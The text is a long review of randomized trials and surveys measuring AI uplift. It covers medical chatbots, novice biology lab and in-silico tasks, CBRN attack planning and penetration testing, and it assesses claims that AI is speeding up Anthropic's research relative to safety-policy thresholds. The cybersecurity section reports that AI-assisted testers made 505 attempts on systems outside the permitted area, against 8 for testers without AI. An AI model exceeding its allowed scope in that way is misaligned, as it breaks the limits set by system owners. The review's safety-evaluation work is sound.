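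In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. About a third of the chatbots' suggestions were correct, and people chose among them only slightly better than chance. Even if every correct final answer came from a chatbot, people who received a correct suggestion kept it only about half the time.

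Counting only the people who described their symptoms fully would reintroduce selection bias, because those people may also be better at searching the internet. The randomized comparison measures what happens when ordinary people get a chatbot, including those who use it poorly.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so the exact figures are out of date. Newer models know more medicine, but that alone won't help someone who leaves out the symptom that matters. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests miss this problem because they start from cases that someone has already put into words. Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had an AI model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people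 did. Testing a model alone therefore can't replace a trial with people, whether patients or novices answering biology questions.

Better design may help people give a chatbot more useful information. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a chatbot, which allows a fair comparison of conversation styles. In one version, users led the conversation. The other four drew out more information, mostly through follow-up questions, and their diagnoses were about 28% more accurate on average. The study measured the accuracy of the chatbot's diagnoses, not whether people made better decisions.

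Selection could still affect this result, because the researchers could check a diagnosis only if the participant reported one from a clinician. Only 1,228 people, about 9%, did. They resembled the other participants in age, gender and type of illness. But if some versions of the chatbot persuaded more people with minor or puzzling symptoms to see a doctor, the researchers would have been comparing the versions on different kinds of cases.

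## What have randomized trials of dangerous-capability uplift found?

Safety researchers want to know whether AI makes people better able to cause serious harm than a search engine already does. Ordinary usage records can't show this, because people who ask a chatbot about virology probably know more virology than people who don't, and the records don't show what they could have done without the chatbot. Researchers therefore recruit volunteers, randomly give some of them access to AI so that the groups start out alike, and have everyone attempt harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to cause harm.

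The first trials, summarized by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), tested only planning, so they don't show whether participants could have carried out their plans. In 2024 the research organization RAND compared plans from 15 teams and found no significant difference between those made with and without AI (p = 0.64). OpenAI's trial that year, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit from AI, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

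### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The research group Active Site tested practical skill in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The group recruited adults in the Boston area through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events, and accepted only people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of the 153 who took part, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol.

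Participants had to be free for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and the trial excluded anyone who refused randomization. That exclusion probably caused less selection than in METR's trials with software developers, because few novices depended on AI for laboratory work.

Before randomization, everyone took the same four-hour course on using AI, which covered writing prompts, uploading images and dealing with false answers. The trial therefore measured how much AI helps novices who have had some training in using it.

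The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For the internet-only group, firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post on them, and could not use email or messaging to get help. They worked alone and received no instruction except on safety. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

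In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasional AI use, in no more than a quarter of their sessions. If that is accurate, the group used AI in at most about 1.3% of its sessions (4/76 × 25%), far too little to hide a large effect. Others may have broken the rules without admitting it, but the blocking seems to have worked much better than the instructions in Shen and Tamkin's pilots, which many people ignored.

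The five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The main outcome measure was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the group without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates (the risk ratio) was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, left it unchanged or more than doubled it. One more success would have raised the AI group's rate to 6.5%, almost the same as the other group's, and three more would have raised the risk ratio to 1.4.

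The trial was inconclusive because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, based on pilot simulations. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. When few people succeed, a trial has low power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

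A trial would need about 440 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%, according to the same formula that gave the planned size of 75 per group. One of the completed trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), puts its cost at $1.9 million with 153 participants and says that finding people who can run such trials well is a bigger obstacle than money.

Hong and colleagues got a P value of 0.759 from a one-sided test, which can detect a benefit from AI but not harm of any size. A P value this high doesn't mean that AI probably has no effect.

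The trial can't show how much of the novices' performance was due to AI, but it is more informative about how well they perform. The method Hong and colleagues used for such rates gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the AI group's success rate, so the forecast of 27% was too high for these participants. According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat.

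Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence. The estimated multiplier for completing all the core tasks is 1.32.

The model's estimates are more precise because it treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so results from tasks with many successes help estimate the effects on tasks with few. If AI is good at explaining how to keep cells alive but bad at DNA assembly, the average effect may describe neither task well. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded.

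The trials found more consistent signs of progress within tasks. For 21 of 22 steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the AI group than in the internet group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this pattern as a positive trend. The pattern is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 might suggest, because the steps come in sequence. If a few extra people in the AI group get past the first step of a task, that group can also be ahead at every later step.

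### How selection returned in the cell culture results

The cell culture task showed the clearest sign of a benefit. Among all participants, 53 of 77 succeeded with AI (68.8%) and 42 of 76 without it (55.3%), a difference that narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). The researchers also ran a per-protocol analysis, which covers only people who followed the trial's plan, here mainly by attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In this analysis, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI (79.7%) and 40 of 64 without it (62.5%), a significant difference (P = 0.025).

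The second result is weaker evidence, though it looks stronger. The coin toss determined who got AI, but participants chose whether to keep attending, and having AI may have affected that choice. Suppose a trial has 80 people per group and AI has no effect on success, so 40 people in each group succeed and 40 fail. Ten people in the AI group leave because they are failing, and ten in the other group leave because they have already finished and are bored.

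| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, of everyone assigned | 40 of 80 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Succeeded, of those who stayed | 40 of 70 (57%) | 30 of 70 (43%) |

The same number of people left each group, but AI now appears to raise the success rate by 14 percentage points.

The published figures allow a partial check for this problem in the real trial. Subtracting the second set of results from the first shows that the per-protocol analysis left out 13 people with AI and 12 without it, including 2 from each group who had succeeded. These rates are nearly equal, so they show no sign of the extreme pattern in the example. But nobody knows how many of the other 21 would have succeeded if they had stayed. If the internet group lost more people who were on course to succeed, the per-protocol analysis overstates AI's benefit.

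The P value of 0.025 is also weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from a one-sided test, and with two groups of 64, a two-sided test would double it to 0.05. Hong and colleagues also tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). AI may well have made cell culture easier, since the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But comparing everyone assigned to each group still gives the better estimate, and its P value of 0.059 is not good evidence that AI didn't help.

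Selection can also affect comparisons of later tasks, because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt to produce a virus. If AI helped weaker participants pass the first task, the AI group attempting the second would include more weak participants and might look worse. Hong and colleagues avoid this by dividing successes by the number of people assigned to each group. They warn that the trial still can't cleanly separate AI's effect on each task from the effects of timing, prerequisites and participants' choices about what to attempt.

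### Larger gains on a computer

A trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and others found a much larger benefit on biology tasks done entirely on a computer (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The researchers gave 57 novices questions and coding problems from eight task sets. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

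This figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The Active Site trial's main result is an odds ratio of 0.78, with a rough interval of 0.2 to 3.0. The two trials' intervals overlap slightly, so chance could explain much of the difference between their results, but probably not all of it.

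The computer trial was not fully randomized. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the questions in six of the eight task sets, alternating between working with AI and without it. This removes differences in ability between the groups, but people could predict when they would next have AI, and may have carried over what they learned from it. The researchers randomly assigned the other 47, who had some programming experience, to do longer coding tasks either with AI or without it.

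The type of task probably explains much of the gap. A novice can get a question right by copying a chatbot's answer, but still has to carry out a protocol after copying it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, AI improved scores on every task set except one, for which the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. AI may therefore have helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right information.

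When a task is hard to carry out, the same relative benefit is also harder to detect. Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of choosing the right plan, from 40% to 80%, but only one in ten novices with the right plan can carry it out. On a written test of planning, AI would raise the success rate by 40 percentage points. In the laboratory, the rate would rise only from 4% to 8%, and detecting that doubling would take hundreds of participants.

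The setting may matter too. Most of the computer tasks had a 90-minute limit, whereas laboratory participants had weeks and unlimited attempts. That gave the internet group time to catch up through trial and error and watching videos. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A four-week trial might have found a larger benefit for cell culture, since the AI group tended to succeed earlier.

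Zhang and colleagues paid most participants by the hour and offered no reward for correct answers, which they give as one reason people working without AI had little incentive to cheat. But those people also had little incentive to persist with a difficult virology question, and they could stop once they felt they had stopped making progress. If they gave up too easily, a more determined person with only the internet would get more than 5% right, and the benefit of AI would be smaller. This probably explains less of the gap than the type of task does, because the laboratory trial also paid by the hour.

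Participants in both trials often did not use the models' full abilities. On two of the computer task sets, models working alone scored 49% and 61%, while novices using AI scored 25% and 42%. These novices would have done better by submitting a model's answer unchanged. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could analyze photographs of an experiment. METR therefore describes such trials as measuring a model's ability and its users' skill together.

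Comparing heavy and light users may not show how important this skill is, because participants chose how much to use AI. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), and took this as evidence against a simple link between use and success. But participants whose cells kept dying may have asked the most questions, which would hide a benefit from heavier use.

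### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The success rate in the laboratory may have been low because novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire through repetition, or because the models gave them bad advice. SecureBio and RAND examined the second possibility by reading the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice.

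They focused on the DNA assembly task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials from a set, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 went on to succeed, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle.

However, many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. Their notebooks showed that they often used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted again, using each person's last attempt.

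| People in the AI group | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | Not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The success rate was 41% (12 of 29) among people who could have succeeded at the practical work, compared with 21% (12 of 56) in the original count. About half of those who requested materials failed because of choices they made before the practical work began.

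The 41% is also subject to selection bias. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful than the rest, and so better at laboratory work. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, but that estimate is probably too optimistic. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate for the practical step could be "as high as 41%".

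The recount also covers only the AI group, so it can't show whether AI led people to make more mistakes than they would have made with a search engine. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but that was before the recount. DNA assembly was the only task in which the AI group had a slightly lower success rate. Recounting the internet group's notebooks in the same way would help show whether bad advice was the reason.

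According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift. How much more is hard to predict from the models' answers alone, because people may still leave out important details or ignore good advice, as they did in Bean and colleagues' medical trial.

Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR's author suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every new model. Once researchers have recruited participants, adding another model is fairly cheap, so a single trial could compare several.

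### A larger trial of planning

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, also studied planning, but with far more people than the 2024 trials. They asked 527 non-experts to plan hypothetical attacks in one of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. On the first day, one group used an AI model that Amazon had not yet released, and the other two groups used only the internet. Subject experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI, and facilitators removed phrases that would have revealed it, such as "the LLM told me".

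The researchers found what they call material uplift only in the radiological field, and the least cause for concern in biology. After Amazon added safeguards, the researchers tested the model again and it no longer exceeded the limits. The quality of the model's advice was a poor predictor of uplift. Experts rated its instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical plans and 68% of radiological plans, but only the radiological field showed material uplift.

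To pass that strict test, AI had to improve at least one measure of plan quality both when people wrote a new plan with it and when they revised an old one. Each improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and equal to at least 10% of the measure's scale. If AI had raised every rating by 8 points out of 100, the researchers would have reported no material uplift, however precise the estimate. Their negative result in biology therefore doesn't mean AI had no effect.

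The comparison for revised plans is also weak because no group revised its plans without AI. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised its plans with AI on the second, so any improvement could have come partly from having four more hours and a second look. Asking the group that worked only without AI to return for the second day would have separated the effect of AI from the effect of revising.

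Even so, the trial was much larger than most. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies includes a 2025 Anthropic trial with 8 to 10 people per condition. Anthropic reported that plans were 2.53 times as good with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as good with Claude Sonnet 4, but gave no statistical tests. In groups that small, one unusually strong participant can change the ratio greatly.

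### Cybersecurity

The clearest benefit comes from a trial with people who already had relevant skills. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, who look for weaknesses in computer systems with the owner's permission. The researchers paired testers with similar experience, then randomly gave one person in each pair access to an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical practice network.

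| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Found a weakness inside the internal network | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI scored higher. If AI made no difference, a result at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about once in 2,500 trials. This trial had roughly a quarter as many participants as the laboratory trial but was far more conclusive, because the effect was large and the scores measured how well people performed, not only whether they completed everything. Pairing also reduced the risk that one group would by chance contain most of the experienced testers.

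The same AI agent working alone scored 76, higher than the average for people using it, but it did not get into the internal network. People working with AI got into the network in 13 of 20 cases, which suggests their judgment contributed something the agent lacked. Yu and colleagues ran the agent alone only once, so its result may have been unusually good or bad. Someone working without AI had the highest individual score, 158.

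The trial may partly have measured the effect of taking AI away from people who were used to it. In the researchers' separate survey of 167 people with penetration-testing experience, 95% had used AI tools for that work in the past year. If the trial's participants were similar, those without AI may have done worse than testers who had never relied on it, which is the problem Heilman and colleagues foresaw at Microsoft. Novices in a biology laboratory were not used to relying on AI for laboratory work.

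AI also made people much more likely to test systems without permission. The AI group made 505 such attempts and the other group made 8. Four people with AI made 87% of their group's attempts. But after Yu and colleagues removed those four and their partners, 11 of 16 people with AI had still made such attempts, compared with 2 of 16 without it.

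## How far can reports from AI users measure the speed-up of AI research?

Faster AI research leaves less time to test each new model, and research could keep accelerating if each model helps researchers build the next one sooner. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for this acceleration, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic reaches the threshold if it sees or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI doing research work, rather than extra computing power or other inputs. That cause is hard to establish at a company whose staff all use AI, because the company has little to compare itself with.

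In principle, Anthropic could make a random half of its researchers work without AI for a few months. But *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code. The researchers without AI would have to relearn an old way of working, and many would probably refuse, as developers did in METR's trials. They would also still depend on code that Claude had written for their colleagues, which would contaminate the control group.

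Even if everyone complied, the trial would only compare how much each half got done. It would not show when the next model would have arrived if nobody had used AI, because both halves work on the same model. METR's fixed-task pilot avoided refusals by giving everyone AI, so it could compare one AI model with another but could not compare working with AI to working without it.

### A survey of 349 technical workers

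Surveys don't need a comparison group, because each respondent guesses their own Y0, the output they would have had without AI. For example, a person who reports getting twice as much done with AI is guessing that their Y0 is half their current output.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. It found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their networks. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200. Half of all participants regularly used Claude Code. METR warns that people who start and finish such a survey may have thought a lot about AI or hold unusual views on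 it.

Respondents answered three questions about value: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's; how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them; and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The median gain in speed, which also counts quick work of little value, was 3 times. On one of the value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

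Comparing a respondent's answers to different questions provides a partial check on them. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced about half its value in one month. METR found a meaningful gap between the answers to these two questions. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents, who gave many inconsistent or impossible answers. Such checks can catch careless answers, but they can miss errors that a respondent makes consistently across questions.

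METR looked more closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two had published work made with AI, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain, or at least that the enormously more valuable work was not visible. Two others described results that did not match what METR thought AI agents could do. One did seem to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the last two. Removing all seven would hardly change a median taken over 349 answers, so these checks are better evidence about extreme claims than about typical ones.

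### Three errors in one answer

A survey average can be wrong because of who answers, which tasks they have in mind, and how well they judge their own speed. A hypothetical company shows how these errors combine. It has 20 heavy AI users, who produce twice as much value with AI as without it, and 80 light users, who produce 1.2 times as much. Ten people from each group answer a survey.

| Quantity | Multiple | Error added |
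|---|---|---|
| Average gain in value, all 100 staff | 1.36 | |
| Average gain in value, the 20 who answer | 1.6 | Who answers |
| Actual speed-up on the tasks they recall | 2.4 | Which tasks they recall |
| Speed-up they report | 3.0 | Misjudging their own speed |

Getting everyone to answer would fix only the first error. Asking about value instead of speed would reduce the second, and fixing the third would require timing the work. A larger survey with the same mix of respondents would still give a figure of about 3.

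Developers in METR's 2025 trial took 19% longer with AI but thought it had saved them 20% of their time, so they overstated their speed by a factor of 1.19 / 0.8, or about 1.5. If people in the 2026 survey overstated theirs by the same factor, the reported gain of 2x would really be about 1.3x. That factor may not apply to the survey, since many developers in the trial were new to their AI tools. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans toward the view that its staff know about the earlier mistake and give more accurate answers, but they may also be overcorrecting or have work that suits AI less well.

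Correcting one error in these reports can worsen another. METR recommends asking managers and productivity researchers about the people around them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* goes further, preferring the opinions of employees who have studied the question to an unbiased sample of staff. These employees may judge the gain better, but a company that picks its most thoughtful forecasters also picks people with strong interests in AI progress.

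### Anthropic asks its staff

Selection at an AI company begins before any survey, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to take a job there. Employees may also have money and reputation tied to AI's success.

The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* says that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 in August 2025. Anthropic reports that they used Claude in 60% of their work and estimated a 50% productivity gain. They also said that 27% of the work Claude helped with would not have been done otherwise. If both percentages measure work in the same way, that is about 16% of all their work, enough for the gain in value to differ from the gain in speed.

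The first question on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was the respondent's name. Some employees may hesitate to tell their employer that its main product doesn't help them when their name is attached to the answer. Respondents also reported from memory how much they had used AI a year earlier, in bands of 20 percentage points.

Anthropic published later surveys in its system cards, which describe its tests of new models. METR's list of these surveys gives the number of replies but not the number of people asked. The surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents. According to wunan, a writer on the forum LessWrong, one card reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3 times among "power users". A mean that far above the median suggests that a few people gave very high answers. A survey of power users also can't show how much typical staff gain.

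METR (2026) criticized the use of such a survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". With fewer than 20 respondents, a single answer shifts a percentage by more than five points. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

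Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack about Claude Mythos Preview, and the median answer in March 2026 was a fourfold gain. Redwood Research complained that nobody outside the company could tell what "fourfold" meant. It might mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI was worth as much to the company as having everyone think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. The second would be a much stronger claim, and Redwood guessed that the equivalent speed-up was about 1.55 times.

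*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put the average gain at about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Slack shows people how their colleagues have voted, so the votes may not be independent. The questions and the people answering them changed as the estimates rose from 1.5 to 2, 4 and 12 times, so the rise may not be a real trend.

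### From faster researchers to faster progress

Even an accurate figure for researchers would not be the speed-up of AI progress. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and models also improve because companies train them with more of it. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. If L is how many times faster researchers work at everything, and the amount of computing power doesn't change, its rough formula is:

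speed-up of AI progress = 1/3 + 2/3 × L^0.55

| Speed-up of researchers (L) | Source of the figure | Implied speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Redwood Research's guess for Mythos Preview | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Kwa's estimate from merged code, explained below | 1.4 |
| 4 | Anthropic's March 2026 poll | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | What a doubling of progress would require | 2.0 |
| 12 | Slack polls in October 2026 | 2.9 |

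The exponent is uncertain, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. For progress to double, researchers would need to be about 21 times as fast if the exponent is 0.3, or about 3.7 times as fast if it is 0.7.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated the speed-up from code output rather than from opinions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as before 2025. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and the value of their work is the square root of the product of code output and other output, then eight times the code makes them √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing else.

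Kwa's result barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. If code is a poor substitute, AI must have sped up coding enormously to produce an eightfold rise, and researchers will have moved much of the time they saved to other work. If it is a good substitute, they will have moved time into coding, so a smaller speed-up explains the same rise.

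A bigger problem is that lines of code are a poor measure of work. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same function, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa's more detailed model gives a gain of about twofold for researchers, and his final estimate is roughly 2.5-fold. Counting merged code avoids self-selection among survey respondents, but the count still includes programs that researchers would never have bothered to write by hand.

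### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how quickly the company's models improve. Unhelpful code and mistaken beliefs about speed don't directly raise that rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took this approach, using data that outsiders rarely see.

METR's work ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

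The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen from March 2024 until then.

| Analysis | Rate of progress compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
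| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the overall uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks give a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. METR's team was also not unanimous about the doubling.

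Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the data from public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Recent unreleased internal models continued the faster trend, which made a lasting acceleration more plausible and raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

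METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress has doubled and the causes add, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 times the old rate. The same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6 for METR's less likely overall rates of 1.3 and 3. If the causes multiply instead, a doubling gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) has a similar estimate of AI's contribution, about 1.7.

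### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR's figures compare a company with its own past, so anything else that changed after October 2025 could explain the difference. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Hiring is harder to rule out. One Anthropic researcher said it was probably the biggest factor, and headcount records alone don't show how much each new person adds.

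The best argument that AI caused the acceleration combines several kinds of evidence. Claude began to write much of the company's code shortly before or during the acceleration. Staff also described how it helped. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas. The baseline period probably makes AI's total effect look too small, because staff were already using Claude in 60% of their work before that period ended.

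Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, calculates that doubling progress would at first require researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast, and perhaps 10 times as fast by now, because the easiest improvements are made first. That is close to the 12 times that staff reported, but the match is weak support because her figure is very uncertain, Redwood Research's formula gives only 5.3, and the polls contain all three survey errors.

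The strongest argument against a causal reading is that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the baseline too low. Suppose its index rose by 10 points a year in that period but would normally have risen by 15. A new rate of 19 points would be 1.9 times the baseline but only 1.27 times the normal rate, and a return to normal would account for more than half of the increase in the rate. The lower figure of 1.4 with all developers' models is consistent with a slow stretch, although Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A slow stretch would also matter for the safety policy, because the policy's threshold refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much.

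New training methods can also accelerate progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. Reasoning models first appeared during METR's baseline period, so they don't readily explain a change after it, but a later advance in training could have had a similar effect. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

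Comparing Anthropic with a rival that doesn't use AI would help to separate these explanations, but every leading developer uses it. A difference-in-differences estimate, which would subtract a rival's acceleration from Anthropic's, could therefore remove much of the effect that researchers want to measure.

METR could not publish all its evidence on the causes because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the redactions protected information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help readers judge the 80%. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

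The public evidence makes it likely that progress at Anthropic sped up and that AI contributed, but readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. The evidence also doesn't show which side of the policy's threshold the company is on. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version of the same document to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of that July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

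## What can a safety evaluation conclude about people who were not in the study?

Researchers can't recruit people who plan to build a weapon, so they measure uplift in other people. Their volunteers answered an advertisement, had time to spare and agreed to be randomly assigned to work with or without AI. People who would misuse AI select themselves by motive, skill, persistence and how much they expect AI to help. Random assignment makes the groups in a trial similar to each other, but not necessarily to attackers.

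Suppose one person in twenty knows enough biology to spot bad advice, and AI raises those people's chance of completing a dangerous task from 1% to 10% but does not help anyone else.

| Group | Share of volunteers | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People AI helps | 5% | 1% | 10% |
| Everyone else | 95% | 1% | 1% |
| All volunteers | 100% | 1% | 1.45% |

A very large trial would correctly find that AI raises the average success rate by 0.45 percentage points. But if the one in twenty are the people who would try, the rate that matters is theirs, which is ten times as high with AI as without it. In that case, an evaluator who applied the trial's average to 100 attempts would expect 0.45 extra successes, when the true figure is 9.

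A trial of ordinary size would probably miss even the average effect. Researchers would need about 9,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.45%. If they could recruit only the people AI helps, about 100 in each group would be enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that groups in Anthropic's 2025 planning trial had at most ten people. A group of ten has a 60% chance of including none of the one in twenty people AI helps.

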